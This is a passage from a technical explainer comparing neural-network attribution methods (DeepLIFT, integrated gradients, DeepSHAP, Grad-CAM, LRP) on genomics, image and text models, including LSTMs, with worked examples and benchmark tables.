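| ReLU that receives x1 | rises from 0 to 3, multiplier 1 | rises from 0 to 2, multiplier 2/3 |
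| ReLU that receives x2 | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 |
| Input of the last ReLU | rises from −1 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| Output | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1/2 | rises from 0 to 1, multiplier 1 |
| Score of x1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x2 | −(1 × 1 × 1/2) = −0.5 | −(1 × 1 × 1) = −1 |

Both pairs add up to 1, so the completeness check cannot detect the problem. It arises because Rescale uses ratios of large steps, which do not obey the chain rule. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale approaches integrated gradients as the difference between input and baseline shrinks, since the ratios then become gradients.

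RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both versions, but it isn't implementation invariant either. For example, two networks can both compute the smallest of three inputs but compare them in different orders. At (2, 1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, a network that compares the first two inputs before including the third gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. One that compares the last two first gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

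Sundararajan and colleagues object that training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and that scores should not differ for that reason. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same argument, warning that scores may otherwise carry information about the architecture. SHAP and LIME satisfy this axiom because both use only the model's predictions.

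The failure does little harm in most practical work. A developer usually explains one fixed network, and two separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so their integrated gradients will differ too. The effect also depends on ReLUs that switch on or off between the baseline and the input. With (5, 1) as the baseline, no ReLU switches in either version of the test function, and DeepLIFT gives −2 and 0 for both. The failure matters more when someone compares scores across architectures, or when an auditor relies on them, since a developer could choose whichever version of a network gives the more acceptable explanation. Integrated gradients gives equivalent versions the same scores, but those scores depend on the choice of path.

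### What the methods found in the artificial DNA

To evaluate the methods, Shrikumar and colleagues took the five closest matches to each motif in every test sequence and added up the scores each method gave to the letters in each match. They used the expected letter frequencies as the baseline, so each position had the values 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 instead of a single letter.

Because of the threshold problem, gradient times input scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished good matches from excellent ones, so weak matches could score far too high. Scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

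In the task that required both motifs, however, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale on every layer occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both. Requiring both motifs is much like taking the smaller of two inputs, and in that case these methods credit only one input. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer eliminated these errors. The best combination kept Rescale on the two convolutional layers, probably because filters that don't fire there represent noise.

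Even DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, which gave the best scores, divided the credit among TAL1 motifs when a sequence contained several. A motif's score therefore depended on the number of copies, and a low score did not mean that the network had failed to detect that copy.

The experiment on handwritten digits used a convolutional network that was 99.2 per cent accurate. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers erased up to 157 pixels, 20 per cent of the image, to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They chose pixels that scored high for the original digit and low for the target, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced the largest shift, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that plateaus and thresholds are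 uncommon in this network. The researchers computed integrated gradients with only 5 or 10 points along the path, but the two settings gave similar results.

DeepLIFT's inventors designed both tests, and the simulation was very simple. Two of them, Shrikumar and Kundaje, later built a harder simulation with Prakash, described in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* (2022). They started with real DNA from five cell types, located the known motifs, scrambled everything else and put the motifs back in their original places. Sequences from the negative class also contained motifs, so a network had to learn which combinations and positions mattered. They then measured how well each method's scores separated letters inside motifs from letters outside.

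DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. In silico mutagenesis is the DNA version of occlusion, which changes each letter to the other three in turn and records the effect on the prediction. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient times input, the method it was meant to improve on. Using 20 integration points instead of 10 gave nearly identical results.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that the problem with integrated gradients is the straight line it follows from the baseline to the input. A network receives each DNA letter as four numbers, one for each possible letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Halfway between an A and a G, the input is half of each, which never occurs in the training data. Along the line, the network's output sometimes moved away from its final value before returning to it.

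Integrated gradients is also disappointing on photographs, though less so. In the pixel-deletion test on ResNet-50 in *Playing the Network Backward*, DeepLIFT ranked first of the five methods, and the class score averaged only 0.08 lower with integrated gradients than with plain gradients.

A method can find the motifs in a sequence, or the object in a photograph, without being faithful to the model. Prakash and colleagues suggest that mutagenesis may have come second because it correctly gave low scores to motifs that had no effect in their context. The other possible reason is saturation, since changing one letter may not be enough to disrupt a motif.

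### Choosing a baseline

In the harder simulation, the choice of baseline affected DeepLIFT more than the choice between its rules. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose prediction is close to zero, so that the scores explain nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero, but using it as a baseline would fill the explanation of an elephant photograph with traces of the alteration.

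Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply by the difference between the input and a baseline, so with a fixed baseline, any part of the input that matches it scores zero, even if the network relies on that part. With a black baseline, for example, every black pixel in an image scores zero. DNA has no equivalent of black, and an all-zero sequence contains no letters.

In genomics, the usual baseline is a shuffled copy of the sequence being explained. Shuffling destroys the motifs but keeps the composition, so the scores reflect the order of the letters and not their frequencies. Real genomes contain unusually few Cs followed by Gs, and a plain shuffle would create many such pairs. Stanford's *deepexplain vs deeplift*, a notebook that compares DeepLIFT software, therefore recommends a dinucleotide shuffle for real data, which preserves the number of each pair of neighbouring letters.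 A plain shuffle is adequate for the artificial DNA because its letters were drawn independently.

One shuffled sequence is not enough because it would match the original at about 26 per cent of positions, given the letter frequencies of the artificial DNA, and the letters at those positions would all get a score of zero. Prakash and colleagues averaged the scores over several shuffles, which consistently worked better than either the all-zero baseline or the baseline of letter frequencies. The benefit tapered off after 20 shuffles. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a current genomics software package, recommends using enough shuffles for the scores to settle. According to the tutorial, nobody really knows the best baseline because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

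### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

The two fast versions of SHAP for neural networks also average over baselines. DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against each of a set of baselines and averages the scores. GradientSHAP uses random sampling to estimate the same average for integrated gradients. Each time, it draws one baseline and one point on the line from that baseline to the input, and multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between input and baseline. The average of these products over many draws approaches the average of the full integrated gradients scores.

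On the test function, the baselines (0, 0) and (5, 1) give scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (−2, 0), which average to (−0.25, −0.25). The averaged scores sum to −0.5, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average baseline prediction of 1.5, so completeness holds relative to that average. However, the averaged score for x1 suggests a weak negative effect, which hides that x1 raised the output compared with the first baseline and lowered it compared with the second.

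Despite their names, neither DeepSHAP nor GradientSHAP generally gives exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP's results depend on how the network is built, as DeepLIFT's do, and GradientSHAP uses the same straight-line path from baseline to input as integrated gradients. In genomics, the distinction between DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP has largely disappeared, and tangermeme calls its method "DeepLIFT/SHAP". SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* applies DeepSHAP to the artificial GATA1 and TAL1 sequences with shuffled baselines.

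### What genomics models use in 2025 and 2026

DeepLIFT with shuffled baselines remains a standard choice for convolutional models of DNA. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, from January 2025, uses it with 20 dinucleotide shuffles to explain seq2PRINT, a model of where proteins bind DNA. *UniChrom*, a 2026 model of contacts between distant stretches of DNA, also uses shuffles, so that a difference in the prediction reflects the loss of motifs rather than a change in composition.

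The ChromBPNet model predicts which stretches of DNA are open to proteins. *ChromBPNet* (January 2025) compared the model's contribution scores for the motif of one protein, CTCF, with scores from a separate model trained on measurements of CTCF binding. The correlation was above 0.89, compared with −0.1 for the total openness of the DNA. This is good evidence that the contribution scores capture more than the model's overall output, although both sets of scores come from models. In 2026, *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* ran DeepLIFT on ChromBPNet models of many cell types and averaged the scores over several copies of each model, which reduces the effect of differences between training runs.

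One reason for the preference is the amount of computation. ChromBPNet reads 2,114 letters at a time, so mutagenesis would take 6,342 forward passes per sequence. DeepLIFT with 20 baselines takes 20 comparisons, each with one backward pass. Another reason is noise in the gradients. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradients on DNA include a spurious part, because they measure changes towards inputs that are not real letters. Training rewards accurate predictions rather than smooth functions, so gradients can be erratic even in a model that predicts well. Statistical corrections can remove some of this noise.

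Integrated gradients is still in use. *BaGGLS* (2025), for instance, sums the method's scores over each motif in simulated sequences, then searches the totals for interactions between motifs.

For the largest models, researchers often return to mutagenesis, which needs no rules for the layers inside. DeepLIFT has trouble with layers that multiply signals together, as attention does. Two studies from 2026 used mutagenesis on large models. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used DeepLIFT/SHAP with 20 shuffles for one model but mutagenesis for Enformer, which contains transformer layers. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* used mutagenesis to explain AlphaGenome (described in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). AlphaGenome read a million letters around each variant, but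 the researchers mutated only a window of 170, which kept the number of altered sequences to about 510.

How well these methods work on the newest models is uncertain. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, examined 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 with the help of a language model, and found that 86 per cent used a single explanation method. Most reported only one to three successful examples. They then ran their own tests on three large DNA models, using five proteins whose binding sites were known from other experiments.

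For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the overlap between the highest-scoring stretch of DNA and the true site was typically above 0.5 with every method. It fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and for GATA1, one of the two proteins in the 2017 simulation. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions rich in particular letters, it was close to zero. In deletion tests on one of the models, integrated gradients did best for most proteins, and DeepLIFT was among the slowest to lower the prediction for CTCF. For SP1 and TBP, removing the top-scored letters barely changed the prediction with any method.

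Zhou and colleagues conclude that the composition of the surrounding DNA interferes with the explanations, but the models may be partly responsible. If a model recognises SP1 sites by the abundance of G and C nearby, a faithful explanation could not single out any short stretch of DNA, and removing a few letters would not change the model's prediction much.

### Faithfulness and speed on a text classifier

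Integrated gradients also did better than DeepLIFT in a comparison on text. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, studied BERTAgent, a transformer that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. To find which words were responsible for each rating, they tested the methods on tweets, very short tweets, film reviews and women's accounts of verbal abuse.

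The researchers first tuned integrated gradients. They tried four baselines, and the worst replaced every word with the token that marks a hidden word. Zeros, the padding token and the average word vector did about equally well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They chose zeros because BERTAgent's output for that baseline was generally closest to zero. Using more than 50 points made almost no difference to either measure, but the completeness error kept falling until about 300 points, so they used 300.

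DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP then had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four collections of text. They were also about ten times faster. The times below are for the very short tweets:

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Sequential integrated gradients | 4.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.05 |

The sequential version explains one word at a time while holding the others fixed. It improved only comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to ten tokens.

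The comparison was uneven because Aghababaei and colleagues tuned integrated gradients but ran DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP with the software's default settings. GradientSHAP's speed suggests it calculated far fewer gradients than the 300 per text used for integrated gradients, and drawing more random samples per text might have improved its scores. DeepLIFT has no equivalent setting, but a different baseline could have changed its results.

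The type of network may explain more of the difference between the two methods than the tuning does. DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients on the convolutional networks for digits, DNA and photographs, but lost to it on BERTAgent and on a large DNA model with transformer layers. Standard software computes correct gradients for attention layers, but it may lack a suitable DeepLIFT rule for them. tangermeme, for example, treats any operation it doesn't recognise as linear, and the scores then usually stop adding up to the difference in the prediction. It checks the sum on every run and warns the user if the gap is too large, so anyone applying DeepLIFT to a transformer can find out whether the software has handled the layers properly before reading the scores.

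## Small recurrent networks, and why Grad-CAM does not apply to them

Attention layers are not the only ones that multiply signals together. An LSTM does it three times at every step of a sequence. From the current item x(t) and the previous hidden state h(t−1), it first computes three gates and some candidate content for its memory:

i(t) = σ(Wi · x(t) + Ui · h(t−1) + bi)

f(t) = σ(Wf · x(t) + Uf · h(t−1) + bf)

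o(t) = σ(Wo · x(t) + Uo · h(t−1) + bo)

z(t) = tanh(Wz · x(t) + Uz · h(t−1) + bz)

It then updates its memory, called the cell state c, and its hidden state:

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · z(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

The W, U and b terms are learned weights and constants. The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 12 per cent of what an item added to the memory remains after 20 steps. A GRU has no separate memory cell and uses an update gate to mix the old hidden state with new content.

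An input can therefore influence the prediction either by putting content into the memory through z or by changing a gate, which alters what happens to content from other inputs. In a film review, "good" might do the first and "not" the second. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods on LSTMs comes from how they treat the gates.

### Grad-CAM on hidden states

A programmer can compute Grad-CAM's formula on an LSTM because the network is differentiable. Selvaraju and colleagues write that their technique can visualise any activation in a deep network. The programmer can treat each hidden unit as a feature map with one cell per time step, average the unit's gradients over the steps, and use that average to weight the map. Adding up the weighted maps gives one score per time step.

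However, these scores do not locate anything in the input, because a hidden state summarises everything the network has processed so far, whereas each cell of a convolutional feature map responds to one region of the input.

For example, a minimal recurrent network adds each input to its state, h(t) = h(t−1) + x(t), and outputs its last state. With the inputs 0, 3, 0, 0, it outputs 3, all of which comes from the second input.

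| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden state | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM on the states | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM highlights every step at which the network's state is 3, including steps 3 and 4, where the input is 0. If the last input is 1 instead of 0, the states are 0, 3, 3, 4, and the map peaks at step 4, although the input at step 2 contributes three quarters of the output.

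A convolutional network can compute the same sum. A filter of width one copies each input into its own cell, and the output layer adds up the cells. The feature map is then 0, 3, 0, 0, every gradient is 1, and Grad-CAM gives the correct scores of 0, 3, 0, 0. Grad-CAM gives the recurrent network a different, incorrect map even though both networks compute the same function, so it lacks implementation invariance.

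Leaving out the averaging, as HiResCAM does, would not help, because all four gradients are equal. Forgetting can hide the problem: if the network halves its state at each step before adding the new input, the states are 0, 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and the map peaks at the right step. But a user who sees only the map cannot tell whether a bright step supplied the evidence or came after it.

Hidden states can also be negative, and in an LSTM a state of −0.9 can carry as much information as one of 0.9. Selvaraju and colleagues use Grad-CAM on feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, where zero means that the filter did not find its pattern. Grad-CAM also discards negative totals. With the inputs 0, −3, 0, 5, the simple network's states are 0, −3, −3, 2, and Grad-CAM keeps only the final 2. Integrated gradients assigns attributions of −3 and 5 to the two nonzero inputs.

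Even a correct map over time would be too coarse for many purposes. If a patient's record contains 20 measurements per hour, the hidden state mixes them, so Grad-CAM would give one score per hour. A doctor would not learn whether blood pressure or oxygen level mattered. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP can score each measurement at each hour.

### Networks that mix recurrence with a grid

A recurrent layer is a problem for Grad-CAM only if it comes before the layer that Grad-CAM uses. Later layers only have to be differentiable. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image-captioning system in which VGG-16 processes the photograph and an LSTM generates the caption. They backpropagated the gradient of the caption's log probability through the LSTM to VGG-16's last convolutional layer and computed the map there. For one caption, the map highlighted a man and a pizza but not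 a woman nearby, whom the caption did not mention.

Grad-CAM has also been applied to visual question answering, where a convolutional network processes an image and a recurrent network processes a question about it. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" covered the red lower part and the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the maps' rank correlation with records of where people looked was only 0.136, though that is better than chance. The maps also cannot show which words of the question mattered.

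A convolutional LSTM replaces the weighted sums inside an LSTM with convolutions, so its hidden state is a grid for each frame of a video. Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (*Interpreting video features*, 2020) computed Grad-CAM on the last convolutional LSTM layer of a network trained on over 220,000 clips of actions such as moving something from left to right. They gave each filter a separate weight in every frame. The maps can show where in the frame the evidence is, but the state at frame 10 still contains information from frames 1 to 9, so a bright area may reflect something that happened earlier.

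To find which frames mattered, Mänttäri and colleagues used a different method, which searches for the shortest stretch of video that most lowers the class score when frozen or played backwards. This suits the task because frame order was essential. Playing whole clips backwards reduced the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.23 to 0.05.

Grad-CAM is easy to apply to one-dimensional convolutional networks for time series, because each cell in the feature map responds to a window of time steps. But if the filters span all the measurements, the heatmap cannot distinguish one measurement from another.

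Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps in their later layers, but they cut an image into patches, and the tokens for the patches can be put back into a grid that Grad-CAM can use. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked 15 attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, on ten measures of faithfulness. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's average rank was 11.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer, compared with 7.0 for ResNet-50 and 6.6 for another convolutional network. The rank may be worse for DeiT because attention has mixed information between patches by the last layer. On retinal scans, however, the gap nearly disappeared (8.6 for DeiT, against 7.6 and 8.2 for the convolutional networks).

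### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Much of the research on explaining LSTMs concerns layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods in the chest X-ray comparison. LRP starts with the prediction itself, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the layers. If neuron k computes the weighted sum z(k) = Σ a(j) · w(j, k) + b(k), each neuron j below it receives a share in proportion to its term in the sum:

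R(j) = Σk [ a(j) · w(j, k) / (z(k) + ε · sign(z(k))) ] · R(k)

The small number ε prevents division by values close to zero. Activation functions pass relevance on unchanged. The constant b(k) also receives a share of the relevance, which is not passed back any further.

On the two-input function at (3, 1), the last ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. LRP gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −1, and the constant absorbs the remaining −1, so the input scores add up to 2 although the prediction is 1. LRP does not compare the prediction with a baseline, and the constants can absorb part of the explanation. Gradient times input gives the same scores here. The two methods always match when ε is zero and the network uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, but they differ on LSTMs.

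The rule for weighted sums does not cover a gate multiplied by a signal. Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing the relevance of such a product:

- Signal-take-all gives everything to the signal and nothing to the gate.
- The proportional rule divides the relevance according to the two values.
- The equal rule gives half to each.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) defends signal-take-all on the grounds that the LSTM's inventors meant gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. The paper also derives the rule from a first-order approximation of the product of gate and signal, taken around the nearest point where that product is zero. At that point the signal is zero and the gate keeps its value, so the approximation assigns nothing to the gate.

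### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested such methods on a task where the right scores are known. Each step of a sequence contains two slots, one holding a random number and the other a zero. The number is in the first slot at two random steps and in the second slot at all others. The network has to add the two numbers in the first slots, or subtract the later from the earlier, and ignore everything else. An LSTM with a single hidden unit can do either.

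They trained 50 such LSTMs for each task until the average squared error was below 0.0001, then explained 2,500 test sequences of 13 or 14 steps. A good method's score for the first number should have a correlation of 1 with that number. The score for the second number should have a correlation of 1 with that number in addition and −1 in subtraction. The last column of the table shows how much of the total absolute score went to the two relevant steps in subtraction.

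| Method | Addition, first and second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Share on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.01, 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |

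Subtraction is harder to explain because the order of the numbers matters. The network can add by summing the first slots without tracking which number came first, but to subtract it has to store whether one of the two numbers has already appeared, which it does with its gates.

Occlusion put three quarters of its score on irrelevant steps. Arras and colleagues suspect that the network performs poorly when one of the two numbers is missing, because every training sequence contained both. Occluding an irrelevant step also leaves zeros in both slots, which never happened in training.

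Among the LRP variants, the rule for gates determines whether the scores are almost perfect or useless. Signal-take-all also did well on a real task, in which a larger LSTM rated the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the highest-scoring word. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and occlusion scored 100. LRP scored 97 and gradient times input scored 66. Occlusion is a demanding standard because deletion tests favour it. LRP also needs only one forward and one backward pass.

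However, according to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, signal-take-all gets worse at the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. This is probably because larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers, and signal-take-all gives the gates no credit.

In the same work, Arras and colleagues show this mistake in a simple game. A player moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward from a record of the game. The network used the moneybag to open the input gate for later coins. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no score, although no coin would have counted without it. The proportional and equal rules, which fail at arithmetic, both detected it.

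### DeepLIFT and the gates

Shrikumar and colleagues initially hoped that DeepLIFT would suit recurrent networks. In a first draft, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), they wrote that the method could handle gated memory units because it copes with sigmoid and tanh functions, which flatten out at both ends. A year later, they listed recurrent networks among the open questions.

DeepLIFT has no rule for products. Suppose a gate rises from 0.4 at the baseline to 0.8, and the signal it multiplies rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Their product then rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6.

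| Treatment of the product | Credit to the gate | Credit to the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Shapley values of the two factors | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Signal takes all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Software that falls back on ordinary gradients where a gate multiplies a signal assigns more credit than there is to distribute, and the error grows over more steps. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues used gradients at the gates of an LSTM that classified sentiment. DeepLIFT and LRP did worse in a deletion test than integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion. Arras and colleagues consider this result inconclusive for recurrent networks, because using gradients at the gates breaks the conservation of relevance that DeepLIFT and LRP rely on.

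*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested the repair in the last row of the table. It treated each gate as a fixed weight for that time step, so the gate received no credit, and used DeepLIFT's Rescale rule everywhere else. The baseline for every word was a vector of zeros.

Their main test joined ten sentences from different documents, had the network classify the mixture, and checked whether the highest-scored word came from a document of the predicted class. In another test, the network predicted from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and a method succeeded if it scored the verb's subject highest. They also compared the methods with a person's lists of relevant words for newsgroup posts. The table gives the percentage of successes on LSTMs.

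| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Human word lists | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, gates as weights | 94 | 78 | 70 | 85 |
| LRP, gates as weights | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |
| Integrated gradients | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 |
| Gradient times input | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| Occlusion | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |

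With the repair, DeepLIFT beat integrated gradients on all four tests, the opposite of what Ancona and colleagues found. The tests also differ in other ways, but the treatment of the gates is a likely reason for the reversal.

Integrated gradients did much better on GRUs than on LSTMs, coming within one or two percentage points of DeepLIFT on every test except the Yelp reviews. An LSTM's cell state can grow large enough to reach the flat part of tanh, whereas a GRU's hidden state stays between −1 and 1. Poerner and colleagues used 50 points along the path and suspect that LSTMs need more. A completeness check would have shown whether using too few points caused the poorer LSTM results.

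LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. It runs the network on short extracts of one to six words instead of deleting words at random, which keeps the word order intact. This worked well when a few words were enough to identify the topic. But to find the subject of a verb, the network may have to connect words that are too far apart to fit in a six-word extract. LIMSSE found the subject 67 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 66 per cent achieved by always choosing the last word before the verb.

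The expected answers in all of these tests are imperfect. A network may use the word "few" instead of the subject to predict a plural verb, and the test would then count a faithful explanation as a failure. This affects all the methods, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the percentages.

### Scores that fade towards the start of a sequence

Arras and colleagues used sequences of at most 14 steps. On longer ones, gradients shrink on their way back to the early inputs. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that when the terms involving the recurrent weights die out, each step back multiplies the gradient by about

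o(t) · (1 − tanh²(c(t))) · f(t)

None of these factors exceeds 1. If their product is 0.8 at every step, the gradient is about 70,000 times smaller after 50 steps.

One test of plain gradients used artificial data with 100 time steps and 100 features per step. The data were random noise, except for a block of features whose values were raised in one class and lowered in the other.

| Position of the block | Accuracy of the LSTM | Overlap of the gradient map with the input |
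|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Last 30 steps | 100.0% | 0.019 |

The first row proves little, although it looks like the most serious failure. With two classes, an accuracy of 53.4 per cent is barely better than guessing, so the LSTM had not learned to use the early steps, and a faithful map should not highlight them. The middle row is better evidence because the network classified almost every example correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the map did not highlight it.

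Ismail and colleagues fix the network instead of the attribution method. At each step, their LSTM receives a weighted selection of all the inputs so far, which gives the gradient a short route back to each of them. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent. This only helps someone who has not yet trained their model.

They chose plain gradients to represent the more complex gradient methods, which is only partly justified. Integrated gradients also uses gradients nearer the baseline, where gates and tanh functions may be less saturated, and it satisfies completeness.

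### LSTMs built by hand

In all these experiments, training determined how the network solved its task, so nobody knew exactly what the right explanation was. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removed this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand. Hao tested occlusion, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all.

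The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its cell state is a counter that goes up with every a and down with every b. As expected, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave positive scores to one letter and negative scores to the other. Plain gradients gave zero everywhere. LRP gave zero to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter was back at zero, leaving no relevance to pass on.

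The other tasks caused more trouble. In one, the network must recognise strings in which an a comes somewhere before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c. Hao built two networks that classify every string correctly. One counts letters and pairs. The other simulates a finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states) and rewrites its whole memory at every step.

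In the string "aacb", the two a's and the b make the answer "yes", and the c is irrelevant. On the automaton network, plain gradients, gradient times input and LRP gave a score only to the final b. Integrated gradients produced maps with no obvious pattern. Occlusion gave a score to the c because replacing a letter with zeros happens to reset this network to its starting state. Occluding the c therefore erases the a's before it from the network's state.

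To measure the damage, Hao took 100 random strings and removed the highest-scoring letters first, until the correct answer became "no". The table shows how much of the string had to be removed.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
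| Plain gradients | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients was close to the best possible result on one network and no better than chance on the other, although the two networks give the same answer on every real string. The method also uses the points between the baseline and the input, where each letter is only partly present and the networks can behave quite differently, so this result does not contradict its implementation invariance. Hao also changed the counting network's scale so slightly that its output moved by less than 0.001, and the map from integrated gradients still changed visibly.

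A fourth network predicts the next closing bracket in strings such as "[([]". Its activations were so saturated that all three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, gave no scores. LRP was the only method that reliably found the matching bracket.

All five methods failed on the automaton. It is less clear how much this matters for trained LSTMs. Hao's networks have extremely saturated gates, and earlier research found that LSTMs readily learn to count, so the counting networks are probably more typical than the automaton. But users rarely know which kind of computation a trained network has learned.

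Hao did not test SHAP, LIME or DeepLIFT. For a string as short as "aacb", the Shapley values are easy to work out by hand if absent letters are deleted instead of replaced with zeros. The answer is "yes" whenever the b and at least one a are present, so the b scores 2/3, each a scores 1/6 and the c scores 0, as one would hope. Both networks give the same scores. Deletion is harmless here because every shorter string is still a valid input, whereas deleting parts of a sentence or medical record usually does not leave a valid input.

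### A comparison from 2025

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and research on text has since moved largely to transformers. A newer comparison by Guo and colleagues includes two LSTMs, one that classifies film reviews and one that sorts news articles by topic. The numbers are each method's average rank among nine methods across ten measures of faithfulness, so lower is better.

| Method | Film reviews | News articles |
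|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 4.6 |

DeepLIFT did badly in the tests by Guo and colleagues, unlike in those by Poerner and colleagues. Guo and colleagues list a baseline of zeros among its settings but no special rule for gates, so their software may have used ordinary gradients there. The results for LIME and KernelSHAP are not a fair test either, since each had only ten altered copies per text, too few to determine a separate coefficient for every word in a review of more than ten words. Guo and colleagues' own method, a network trained to produce explanations, came first or tied for first on both LSTMs, but they had trained it to do well on measures of this kind.

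They marked Grad-CAM as not applicable to the LSTMs. They marked LRP the same way, although it does work on LSTMs, so the entry reflects their choice of methods for text and is not independent evidence against Grad-CAM. Both LSTMs process text, so the ranking is a weak guide to networks that process measurements, such as those trained on hospital records.

A method can run on an LSTM without errors and still be unsuitable for it. *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, an example in SHAP's documentation, applies DeepSHAP to a 128-unit LSTM, using 100 film reviews as baselines. It explains ten predictions and plots the first, but doesn't test whether the scores are faithful. It also warns that each feature is a position in the text, so averaging scores over many reviews would combine unrelated words that share a position, such as the fifth word of each review. For a global summary,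 the scores have to be grouped by word first.

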